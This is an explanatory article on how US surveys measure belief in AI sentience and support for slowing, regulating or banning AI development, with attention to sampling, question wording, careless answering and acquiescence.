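# Survey links between believing AI is sentient and support for restricting AI development

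## The surveys and how to read a link between two opinions

Pollsters and academic researchers ask the public whether any existing artificial intelligence (AI) system has feelings, and whether a future one could. They also ask whether AI development should be slowed down or regulated, or parts of it banned. Here, a system is sentient if it can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

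Reports usually give the answers about AI sentience and the answers about restricting AI development separately. To see whether the two opinions go together, we need to compare people who say that some AI is sentient with people who do not, and check which group is more likely to want AI development slowed. It could be either group. People who see a mind in a machine may fear what it will do, or may dislike the idea of companies manufacturing things that can suffer, and either worry could lead them to support a slowdown. But they may also like AI, talk to it every day and trust it, which could make them less likely to support one.

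AI sentience and restrictions on AI development both reached a wide public as topics within a year. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's large language model LaMDA (a program trained on massive amounts of text to generate text) was sentient. The episode alerted people to the possibility of living with sentient AI, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, though scientists and philosophers generally would not agree that LaMDA is sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) discusses all three events as background to the survey that supplies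 much of the evidence on the question.

### The AIMS survey

That survey is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group that studies "digital minds", started it in 2021 to track what US adults think about AI, and about sentient AI in particular. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report the first wave, which 1,232 adults answered in November and December 2021, before LaMDA made the news. Another 1,169 adults answered the second wave in April and May 2023, just after the pause letter (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey Supplement 2023*, a one-time survey, ran from May to July and had 1,099 respondents. The third main wave, in late 2024, happened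 to have 1,099 as well, so the two are easy to confuse. The institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, which Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions without giving results.

The main questionnaire asks whether any current AI is sentient and whether respondents support a global ban on developing sentience in AI, but it has no question about slowing AI in general. The supplement keeps the question about current sentience and adds questions about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down, and about a ban on AI smarter than humans. Of the three surveys from 2021 and 2023, only the supplement asked the same people about both current sentience and slowing AI in general.

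The two questionnaires also prompt people to think about AI differently. The main survey is explicitly about the moral treatment of sentient AI, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 report that it probably implied that sentient AI was possible, which may have influenced people who doubt it. The supplement is about risk and safety. Its designers put the moral questions after the safety questions so that they would not affect the safety answers, and dropped the word "sentient" from several items otherwise shared with the main survey. A link found in one survey may therefore differ in strength in the other.

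Recruitment was similar across the surveys. Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other panel companies, which keep lists of people willing to take surveys, supplied the respondents under quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weighted the answers so that each respondent from an underrepresented group counted for slightly more than one person, and each respondent from an overrepresented group for slightly less. They used raking, which adjusts the weights to match the census on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the process until all the traits match at once.

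Unequal weights make the results noisier. The effect was largest in the 2021 wave, whose 1,232 respondents carried about as much information as 942 equally weighted ones. That puts the margin of error on a percentage near 50 at roughly 3 points either way. The 2023 samples needed much less correction (1,169 respondents were equivalent to 1,109, and the supplement's 1,099 were equivalent to 1,082). Weighting on these traits can't guarantee balance on others, such as interest in AI.

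The institute preregistered each wave, meaning it publicly filed its hypotheses and methods in advance. This is a safeguard in a survey with dozens of items, where some pair of answers will always correlate by chance and a researcher who goes looking will find it. However, the team filed the 2021 plan in October of that year and amended it in December after a change to the sampling, but the amendment wasn't approved until January 2022, just after data collection had ended. The regressions in the supplement that relate attitudes to demographics were not preregistered. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues point to the raw files and the analysis code in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, so anyone who doubts a published correlation can recompute it.

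Respondents saw definitions of the main terms, including the definition of sentience given above. "Robots/AIs", the phrase in most items, covered any "intelligent entities built by humans", including robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs, with or without a body, now or in the future. This definition is so broad that one person may picture a chatbot and another a film android when answering the same question. Other terms were not defined, including "welfare" and "moral circle" in the main survey and "artificial general intelligence" in the supplement.

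Most attitude items in the main survey offered "No opinion" as an answer, and the published percentages of agreement leave out everyone who chose it. If 15 people in 100 have no opinion and 60% of the rest agree, the published figure is 60%, though only 51 of the 100 agreed. When the researchers combine items into an index, they instead place "No opinion" at the midpoint of a 7-point scale, because they judged that dropping these people would lose too much data and could bias the estimates. This choice is defensible, but it counts someone with no opinion about anything as moderate about everything. When the average answers on two scales are both above the midpoint, such people can produce a slight positive correlation between the scales.

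Each wave also has new respondents. Anthis and colleagues call AIMS longitudinal in their abstract, a word that often means following the same people over the years, but the institute excluded earlier respondents from later waves. AIMS can therefore show changes in the population but not in any given person. Between 2021 and 2023, US adults came to see somewhat more mind in current AI and also felt more threatened by it (two of only nine statistically significant changes among 93 comparisons, according to Pauketat and colleagues in the 2023 report). Seeing minds in AI may have made people nervous, but the data fit just as well with one group of Americans becoming more impressed and a different group becoming more afraid.

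### What changed when the sample changed

Much research on how people perceive artificial minds uses Prolific, an online platform where researchers recruit participants quickly and cheaply, rather than samples like these. In November and December 2024 the institute gave the AIMS questionnaire to 1,099 adults from the usual national panels and 1,510 from Prolific, using the platform's "Representative Sample" option. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found statistically significant differences between the two samples on 82% of the items.

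| | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Say sentient AI exists now | 17% | 11% |
| Say it does not | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Say sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

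Compared with the national sample, the Prolific sample was also more educated and more liberal, and far fewer people in it reported an income of $100,000 or more (about 6%, against 47%).

Reweighting the Prolific sample to match the country on age, income, politics and experience with AI would not remove most of the difference between Prolific users' answers and those of other Americans. Pauketat and colleagues tested how much such reweighting could do with a decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into a part that their different make-up accounts for and a remainder. Make-up accounted for 7.6% of the gap in caution about sentient AI (an index that includes the ban question) and 4.3% of the gap in moral concern about AI. For mind perception, the degree to which people attribute faculties such as feelings or reasoning to AI, the Prolific sample's make-up predicted a higher score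 than the national sample's, but its actual score was lower, at about 41 against 46 on a 100-point scale.

So a percentage from a Prolific study is a percentage of Prolific users. It is less clear whether a link between two opinions is also specific to them, because the comparison covered levels of opinion and not correlations. If Prolific users gave every answer half a point lower than everyone else, each correlation would stay the same. The correlations would change if people who talk to chatbots connect sentience with policy differently from people who never have, and the Prolific sample had more than twice the share of people who had talked to one. Experiments are less affected because random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but their results may still not apply to people unlike the participants. Many researchers will keep using Prolific anyway. A commenter on the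 forum copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* roughly estimated that an Ipsos sample costs 40 to 50% more than a Prolific one and takes about twice as long to collect.

The table doesn't show whether the people in either sample who believe AI is sentient, or could be, are the ones who back the ban. Comparing the two samples therefore can't establish a link between the opinions, and the apparent direction of the link depends on which row is used. The national sample has more support for banning sentient AI and more people who think AI is already sentient (first row), but fewer who think sentient AI is possible (fourth row).

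### Separate percentages and joint answers

Three invented towns make the point more exactly. Each has 100 residents, of whom 20 say AI is sentient and 60 want AI slowed.

| Want AI slowed | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 who say AI is sentient | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) |
| Among the 80 who do not | 48 (60%) | 42 (52.5%) | 54 (67.5%) |
| Among all 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

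In all three towns, 20% of people believe AI is sentient and 60% want a slowdown. But compared with non-believers, believers are equally likely to want a slowdown in Town A, much more likely in Town B and much less likely in Town C. The first two rows are a cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another. Making one requires both answers from each person.

Real cross-tabulations are harder to interpret. AIMS respondents can answer "not sure" about whether any current AI is sentient, and 38% of the national sample did so in 2024, so the group that does not say AI is sentient includes both people who firmly deny it and people who are undecided. Only about 187 of 1,099 respondents (17%) said AI is sentient, and a percentage based on so few people can easily be off by 7 points.

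A correlation condenses such a table, or two sets of ratings, into one number between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who score higher on one question tend to score higher on the other, negative when they tend to score lower, and zero when there is no straight-line relationship. Town A's correlation is 0, Town B's is about 0.31 and Town C's is about −0.31. The Sentience Institute's supplement gives two sets of benchmarks for small, medium and large correlations. The traditional benchmarks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, while an analysis of results from preregistered psychology studies suggests 0.04, 0.16 and 0.41. Lopsided answers to yes-or-no questions can limit how high a correlation can go. Even if all 20 believers in a town like these wanted a slowdown, the correlation would be only 0.41.

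Researchers use regression to account for several influences at once by predicting one answer from a set of others. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. A standardized coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in one predictor when the others are held fixed. Standardizing makes results on different scales comparable. For example, the Prolific and national samples differed by 5.0 points on mind perception and 0.3 on caution, but these raw gaps can't be compared directly because the first scale runs to 100 and the second to 7.

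A correlation between two opinions doesn't establish why they go together, and two possible explanations are easy to confuse. One is a confounder, a trait that influences both opinions and so can create or hide a link between them without either causing the other. For example, someone who reads a lot of AI news might pick up from it both the idea that chatbots have feelings and the idea that the industry should be restrained. Survey habits can also be confounders. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which is known as acquiescence, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 report that it may have inflated some of their results. The other explanation is a mediator, a step through which one opinion influences another. For example, a person might decide that AI is sentient, fear it for that reason, and therefore want it slowed.

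The difference between a confounder and a mediator matters when researchers adjust for other variables. Holding a confounder fixed removes a false link, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of a true one, even though the calculation is the same. Fear of AI is a mediator if it comes from the belief in sentience. It is a confounder if people who are already fearful are quicker both to see a scheming mind in the machine and to want it stopped. A survey that asks everything in one sitting can't show which came first, and neither can surveying new respondents in each wave. That takes an experiment that changes one of the opinions and measures what happens to the other.

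## What surveys count as believing that AI is sentient

Surveys offer at least four ways to separate people who believe AI is sentient from everyone else. Believers could be those who think that some AI is sentient now, that AI could become sentient one day, that it will do so by a certain date, or that AI already has some degree of feeling, whether or not they call it sentience. The choice greatly affects how many people count as believers. In the AIMS data from late 2024, 17% of the national sample say that some AI is already sentient, but 55% do not deny it.

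### Sentient now or possible one day

AIMS respondents answer two short questions, one on whether any "robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient and the other on whether "it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient".

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient: yes | 18.1% | 18.8% | 17% |
| No | – | 42.2% | 45% |
| Not sure | – | 39.0% | 38% |
| AI could ever be sentient: yes | 34.8% | 38.2% | 35% |
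| No | 23.7% | 23.8% | 25% |
| Not sure | 41.5% | 38.0% | 40% |

The 2021 figures come from the Sentience Institute's write-up of the first wave, and the 2023 figures come from Anthis and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from the national sample that Pauketat and colleagues compared with Prolific, and they replace the 2023 figures as the current estimates for both questions. They are raw percentages without census weights, and with samples of this size a change of a point or two is within the margin of error. Neither that comparison nor Pauketat's summary of 2025 gives results from the 2025 wave, so the latest figures here are from late 2024.

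About 18% of people believed in 2021, before the LaMDA story and ChatGPT, that some AI was already sentient, and about the same share believed it afterwards. One explanation is that many of the people who say yes aren't thinking of chatbots. When asked about "robots/AIs", they could have in mind a humanoid robot in a video or a secret military system. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of US adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8% named robots and science fiction. But those people were responding to "AI" alone, and "robots/AIs" presumably makes more people think of robots. Another explanation is that a fairly constant share of respondents will say yes to a question like this whatever is happening in AI.

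The 2023 supplement also includes a narrower question, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?", which *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) lists next to the one about any existing AI. Naming ChatGPT makes it clear which system the respondent has in mind. Comparing answers to the two questions also helps check the data. ChatGPT is an existing AI, so anyone who says it is sentient should also say that some existing AI is. A person who says yes about ChatGPT and no about existing AI has misread one of the questions or answered without thinking, but a person can consistently say no about ChatGPT and yes about existing AI.

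People may disagree about whether a chatbot's abilities show that it has subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked US adults and AI researchers which tasks an AI could perform at human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities listed. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful as a therapist might therefore conclude that it must feel something, even if a researcher would not.

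In 2024, 45% of the national sample said that no existing AI is sentient, but only 25% said that sentient AI is impossible. If people answered consistently, at least 20% of the sample thought that no AI is sentient yet but didn't rule out that one could be. This group is easy to overlook when researchers compare people who think AI is already sentient with everyone else, although a ban on developing sentient AI makes the most sense to people who think it is possible but doesn't exist yet.

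### Dates and probabilities

People do not always answer questions about AI sentience consistently. In the AIMS question about timing, respondents type the number of years until robots/AIs will be sentient, or enter a code for "already" or "never". The question begins with "If you had to guess" and has no "not sure" option. In the 2023 answers that Anthis and colleagues report, 20.0% said that AI was already sentient, close to the 18.8% who said so on the yes/no question. But only 10.0% said "never", compared with the 23.8% who had said that sentient AI could never be possible. Both questions were in the same survey, so at least about 14% of respondents must have called sentient AI impossible and also either guessed a date for it or said that it already existed.

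Some of these respondents may have missed the instruction for entering "never". Others probably had a mild doubt, which they expressed as a "no" on one question and a large number of years on the other. Either way, more than half of the apparent disbelief in future sentience disappears when people are asked for a number of years instead.

The median estimate of the time until AI becomes sentient was 10 years in 2021 and 5 years in 2023, but the change was not statistically significant, according to Pauketat and colleagues in the 2023 report. (The same passage describes a drop of three years, which doesn't match the two medians.) The researchers counted "already" as 0 years and left out everyone who said "never", so the 5-year median covers only people who think AI is already sentient or will be.

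The codes also changed between waves. In 2021 respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", while in 2023 they typed 0 for "already" and −1 for "never". Someone who typed 0 just to get past the question would have been excluded from the median in 2021 but would have lowered it in 2023. The apparent shortening is therefore weak evidence of a real change in opinion.

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They asked for the probability of AI having "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving (seeing or hearing, for example) and feeling pleasure or pain. This is broader than sentience, because a machine that experienced colors but never enjoyed or minded anything would have subjective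 experience without being sentient. A careful respondent should therefore give subjective experience at least as high a probability as sentience.

| Median probability that an AI with subjective experience exists | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The two groups' overall timelines did not differ significantly, but the public was more inclined to think that such systems will never exist.

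The median probability of 5% for 2024 is compatible with the AIMS result, in which 17 or 18% of people said yes, because the two figures measure different things. The median shows only that half of the public gave a probability of 5% or less. Some people gave much higher numbers, which raised the average to 16%. That average is close to the AIMS figure, but it is not the share of people who believe AI is sentient. An average of 16% could come from everyone answering 16%, or from 16 people in 100 being certain and the rest ruling it out. With an average that low, at most about a third of people can have answered 50% or higher, so the group of believers could easily be as large as the one in AIMS.

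Answers in this survey also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave a probability for each date, as in the table, and others gave the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The public's median years were 2030, 2050 and 2075. So the typical person asked for a year was 90% sure of AI with subjective experience by 2075, while the typical person asked for a probability was only 60% sure by 2100. People asked for a year could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. The median forecasts under the two versions did not differ significantly once the researchers fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers, so the problem seems to mostly affect the years given for high probabilities.

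The public's 50% year of 2050 is also more than two decades later than the AIMS median, which works out to 2028. The different definitions can't explain this, since AI should meet the broader definition sooner. A more likely reason is that the AIMS question pushes people to guess when sentient AI will arrive, without asking how sure they are that it will.

*Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that year's research, describes an expert forecasting survey in which most participants gave at least a 4.5% probability to conscious AI existing in 2025. A person who put the probability at 4.5% would probably answer "no" or "not sure" to a yes/no question, and so couldn't be distinguished from someone who thinks the idea is absurd.

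### Degrees of feeling

AIMS respondents also rate how much current AI has various mental capacities, from 0 to 100. In the 2023 survey, "having feelings" averaged 36.5, while 18.8% of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient. These results are compatible, although the rating seems to show far more belief than the yes/no question does.

Suppose ten people rate AI's feelings at 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 85, an average of 36.5. Eight of them attribute at least some feeling to AI, but if each would call AI sentient only at a rating above 65, just two would say it is sentient. A newspaper could report from these ratings that 20% think AI is sentient or that 80% think it has feelings.

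The yes/no question records only whether a person has passed their own threshold for saying yes, while the scale also lets people express weaker belief and doubt. A rating of 30 could mean that someone sees a 30% chance that AI has feelings, or that they are certain it has faint ones. Someone with no idea may choose a number near the middle. Asking "to what extent" AI has feelings probably also makes it easier to answer with a small amount.

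The public can be skeptical that AI is sentient and still attribute many mental states to it. Dreksler and colleagues cite Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 study of the consciousness people attribute to ChatGPT among the surveys that found people skeptical about current systems but open to the possibility in future ones. They also cite it to support the idea that people may attribute more mental states to AI as they use it more.

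Most analyses use a mind perception index, which averages ratings of several capacities, rather than the rating for feelings alone. The index in the main AIMS survey covers four capacities, two about feeling (experiencing emotions and having feelings) and two about thinking (thinking analytically and being rational). Someone who rates AI at 80 on both thinking items and 0 on both feeling items scores 40. That is not far below the 2024 national average of 46, even though the person thinks AI feels nothing.

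The supplement's index is even further from sentience. It averages ratings of 14 capacities of large language models, and 12 of them are things like understanding human values, being friendly, seeking power and deciding their own goals. Pauketat and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to rate alike, and found three. The largest, which combines thinking with getting along with humans, accounted for 39% of the variation in the ratings. Self-direction, including power-seeking, accounted for 22%, and feelings and emotions accounted for 12%.

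People with high scores on this index may therefore support or oppose slowing AI for reasons that have little to do with sentience. They may oppose slowing it because they think ChatGPT is clever and friendly, or support slowing it because they think ChatGPT has its own goals and wants power.

### People who are hard to classify

The largest group with an unclear position is the 38% who say they are not sure whether any existing AI is sentient. If researchers leave them out, believers make up 27% of those who gave a definite answer. Keeping them in the total but not counting them as believers gives the usual 17%. Counting them as believers, because they at least don't deny it, gives 55%. In the Prolific sample, the same three methods give 15%, 11% and 36%.

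"Not sure" can be a considered answer. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public how likely it is that we could tell if an AI had subjective experience, the median answer was only 60%. Someone who sees a 40% chance of missing it has a good reason not to rule it out. But nearly half of the national sample had none of the experiences with AI listed in the survey, and some people who chose "not sure" have probably never thought about the question. People who are worried but unsure, people who are uninterested, and people who firmly answer "no" may all have different views on AI policy, so it is better to report "yes", "no" and "not sure" separately.

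A person who rates AI's feelings at 30 out of 100 can answer "no" to the sentience question without contradicting themselves, for the reasons above. The yes/no question puts them in the same group as someone who rates feelings at 0, although their rating is far from 0 and close to the average. If people at 30 want AI slowed more often than people at 0, the ratings will correlate with support for a slowdown, even if everyone involved would deny that AI is sentient. Such a correlation would be a real finding about how much feeling people see in AI, but it could hold even if the minority who say that AI is sentient had no unusual views on policy.

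Then there are people who tick "yes" without reading the question.

### Careless answers

Opt-in panels like the ones AIMS uses usually give members a small reward for each survey, and someone who mainly wants the reward can get it faster by not reading the questions. If these people are a small part of the sample, they barely affect the estimate of a common opinion. But when an opinion is rare, their mistaken answers can outnumber the real ones, because nearly everyone in the sample could give the rare answer by mistake.

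The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers that the survey would find if 10% of respondents were careless and the question offered "yes", "no" and "not sure".

| True "yes" share among attentive people | If careless people choose at random | If careless people all choose "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 28% |
| 60% | 57% | 64% |

Suppose 10 in 100 respondents answer carelessly, either at random or by always saying yes. An opinion that 60% of people hold would still measure about 60% in both cases. An opinion that 2% hold would look more than twice as common with random answers and about six times as common with automatic yeses. The effect on belief in current AI sentience, which measured 17%, falls between these. The true figure among attentive people would be 15% if the careless respondents answered at random, but only 8% if they all said yes.

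Careless answers can distort a comparison between believers and others even more. In the last case, there were 10 careless people who said yes to everything and 7 attentive believers. If 60% of attentive people want AI slowed, whether or not they think it is sentient, there is no link between the two opinions. Yet the survey would show 84% of the 17 apparent believers supporting a slowdown (the 10 careless people and about 4 of the attentive believers), against 60% of everyone else. Careless people who answer at random tend to hide a real link instead, because their answers on policy are unrelated to their answers on sentience.

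The supplement includes an attention check, which follows a sentence about the history of robots with the instruction, "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." This should catch most people who answer at random, since only about one in seven would pick the right option on a 7-point scale. But it won't catch people who agree with everything, because "Agree" is the correct answer. Those people could create a false link between believing AI is sentient and supporting restrictions.

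The same questionnaire contains a better test for people who say yes out of habit. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether people had heard of 13 real AI companies, systems and techniques, such as DeepMind and AlphaFold, and three fake ones included to check accuracy ("Talos Systems", "Amari" and a "singular classifier"). An attentive person could misremember one plausible name, but someone who claims to know all three is probably saying yes out of habit. An analyst with the raw data could drop these people and check whether the share who believe AI is sentient falls, and whether any link between that belief and support for restricting AI development weakens.

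Some answers in the 2024 data look too high. In the national sample, 15% said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, though only 29% had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. On Prolific, 32% said they had read such a book. I would not take 32% literally, though people may have answered honestly with a loose idea of what counts as a book on the subject.

Random answering can't fully explain why the national sample has a higher share of believers than the Prolific sample, even though Pauketat and colleagues describe Prolific as a platform known for high-quality data. People choosing at random among three options would pick "not sure" 33% of the time, so adding them to a sample like Prolific's, where 25% are not sure, could not raise that share above 33%, yet it is 38% in the national sample. At least some of the difference must come from something else, such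 as real uncertainty among people who have had little to do with AI.

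## What surveys count as support for restricting AI

In a single AIMS questionnaire, support for restricting AI ranges from about half of respondents to more than seven in ten, depending on the question. The mildest question is whether AI is developing too fast, while others are about outright bans. People who believe that AI is sentient could differ from everyone else on one of these questions but not on another.

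*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the following results from the 2023 supplement, listed roughly from mild to severe. The sentience ban comes last because it doesn't really belong on the same scale.

| Opinion or proposal | Agree or support |
|---|---|
| The pace of AI development is too fast | 48.9% |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71.3% |
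| A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69.1% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71.0% |
| A ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 62.9% |
| A ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64.4% |
| A ban on developing sentience in AI | 69.5% |

Support for bans on smarter-than-human AI and on the data centers to train it is only 7 or 8 points lower than support for regulation to slow AI development. That gap is surprisingly small, since anyone who wants a technology banned presumably wants it slowed too, while plenty of people might want it slowed but not banned. The bans may be nearly as popular because they are narrower. A ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave today's chatbots alone, whereas slowing development in general might delay the next version of something the respondent uses. Or many respondents may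 feel a general unease about AI and agree with most proposals to restrict it. Support for bans on robot-human hybrids (72.3%) and AI-enhanced humans (71.1%) fits the second explanation, since both were more popular than a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

The first row measures an opinion about AI, not support for a policy, and far fewer people hold that opinion than support the policies that would follow from it. Part of the gap arises because the total includes the 18.6% who were not sure about the pace. Without them, the share saying "too fast" rises to 60%. The remaining gap of 11 points suggests that some people support a slowdown even though they see nothing wrong with the current pace or have no view of it. When pollsters make people choose between directions, a majority still prefers slowing down. The Sentience Institute cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which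 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. On a more detailed version of the question, the figures were 72% and 15%.

The proposed six-month pause is limited in length and scope, but support may not depend much on the time limit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven, which could take far longer than six months. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute organized the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral pollster, but its result is close to the 69% support for a six-month pause that the polling company YouGov found in 2023.

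Support for the sentience ban was 61.5% in the main 2023 survey, which finished around the time the supplement started. The 8-point difference is about twice what chance would usually produce between samples of this size. Anthis and colleagues note that the supplement ran later and focused more on risks to humans. Support for the bans on hybrids and enhanced humans was also about 5 points higher in the supplement, which suggests that the surrounding questions made people more cautious about all three. The 69% in the paper's abstract comes from the supplement, and 61 or 62% would be a fair citation of the main survey.

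Before the 2021 wave, the median forecaster the institute consulted expected 24.4% support for a sentience ban, but actual support was 57.7%. The latest AIMS figure is 66%, from the national sample of late 2024.

### Opinion in 2026

Most of the 2026 polls are about how fast AI is advancing. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll published in May. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarizes the most recent poll, which the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted with 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. The table lists these polls alongside the AIMS supplement.

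| | Too fast | Fine or about right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement, May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The 27% figure comes from *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

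The share saying "too fast" has probably grown since 2023, but the size of the change is uncertain. The February and September 2026 polls found similar shares, 63% and 64%, but 16% of people were undecided in February, while the September answers add up to 99% without any undecided people. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share saying "too fast" was 60% in the AIMS supplement, 75% in February and 65% in September, so the increase is either 15 or 5 points, depending on the 2026 poll used. AP-NORC also used a probability-based panel, unlike AIMS. Because three different organizations ran these polls, they are not good evidence that the share rose and then fell in 2026.

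In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. If people who believe AI is sentient lean toward a different party than everyone else, any comparison between the two groups would have to account for this 22-point gap.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted September 16 to 18, in which very few people thought AI should be stopped completely. They preferred to slow it down, and more of them saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it. But most also thought the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive, and must do so faster than China. These views are compatible if people want every country to slow down, but they are harder to reconcile with a policy that slows only American companies.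 If a question just mentions "slowing AI development", respondents can't tell which of these it means.

The CBS result doesn't contradict the AIMS majorities for bans, because those bans cover particular kinds of AI and not the whole technology. Questions about data centers also differ in what they cover. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in October 2026 and described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is almost the same as the 64.4% in the AIMS supplement who supported a ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, but the newer question covers new data centers of any kind. Opposition was even higher to building them in people's own communities. Someone who fears smarter-than-human AI should oppose a data center equally wherever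 it is built, so at least some of the opposition is probably about living near one.

### People who agree with both sides

Many of these percentages count people who agreed with a statement, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says, could inflate them. The supplement includes a direct check, with one question about supporting government regulation that slows AI development and another about opposing it. The Sentience Institute reports that 71% said they supported it and 37% said they opposed it. Those figures add up to 108%, but the total shouldn't exceed 100%, since nobody should both support and oppose the same regulation.

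If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them must have agreed with both. The true share could be much higher, because the totals stay the same if each additional person who agreed with both is matched by one who agreed with neither. The table shows three combinations of answers that give totals of 71% and 37%.

| | Least overlap | Some overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
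| Agree with both | 8% | 18% | 37% |
| Only support it | 63% | 53% | 34% |
| Only oppose it | 29% | 19% | 0% |
| Agree with neither | 0% | 10% | 29% |

The share of people who consistently support slowing regulation could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 63%. Consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points in every case, because anyone who agrees with both statements adds the same amount to each side. So the conclusion that more people want such regulation than don't is safe from acquiescence, but the 71% is not. (This assumes that the two percentages have the same base, which is only roughly true if more people skipped one question or had no opinion on it.)

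Only some of the people who agreed with both statements did so out of habit. Others probably missed the word "oppose", and some may have had mixed feelings and chosen "somewhat agree" twice. The attention check wouldn't have removed people who agree out of habit.

Anthis and colleagues also tested the wording of the pause question. The original presented the arguments for a pause, so they asked the same "support" question from the critics' point of view. Support was 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the original, so the arguments in the question evidently introduced little bias. The test is less informative about acquiescence, because someone who habitually agrees would have answered "support" to both versions.

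Analysts can also use the reversed regulation question to check whether acquiescence explains any link between belief in AI sentience and support for restrictions. If people who believe AI is sentient want it slowed more than others do, they should agree more often that they support regulation that slows AI and less often that they oppose it. If they are just more inclined to agree with survey statements, they will agree more often with both. Analysts could also reverse the scores on the second question and average the two, so that someone who answers "agree" to both falls at the midpoint of the scale and isn't counted as a supporter.

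### Majorities for a ban in one survey but not in another

At least 61.5% of AIMS respondents backed a sentience ban, but Dreksler and colleagues found no majority for anything similar in May 2024. They asked US adults and AI researchers what governments and developers should do about AI systems with subjective experience. The table paraphrases the statements, and dashes mark percentages not given in the paper's main text.

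| AI with subjective experience | Public agree | Public disagree | Researchers agree | Researchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | – | 66% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 66% | – | 41% | 40% |
| Governments should never regulate it | – | 70% | – | 78% |
| Developers should start using safeguards now | 85% | – | 68% | – |

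The public was more restrictive than the researchers on every statement except the one about never regulating, but most people wanted regulation rather than a ban. The 66% support for immediate regulation is close to the 71% support in AIMS for regulation that slows development. The two questions are not equivalent, though, because a government could require safety tests or warning labels without slowing AI development much.

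Neither timing nor sampling error can explain the disagreement over bans. AIMS found 66% support for a sentience ban in late 2024, only about half a year after Dreksler and colleagues ran their survey. They showed each respondent a random seven of fourteen statements, so only about 410 members of the public would have rated the ban, but the margin of error is still less than 5 points.

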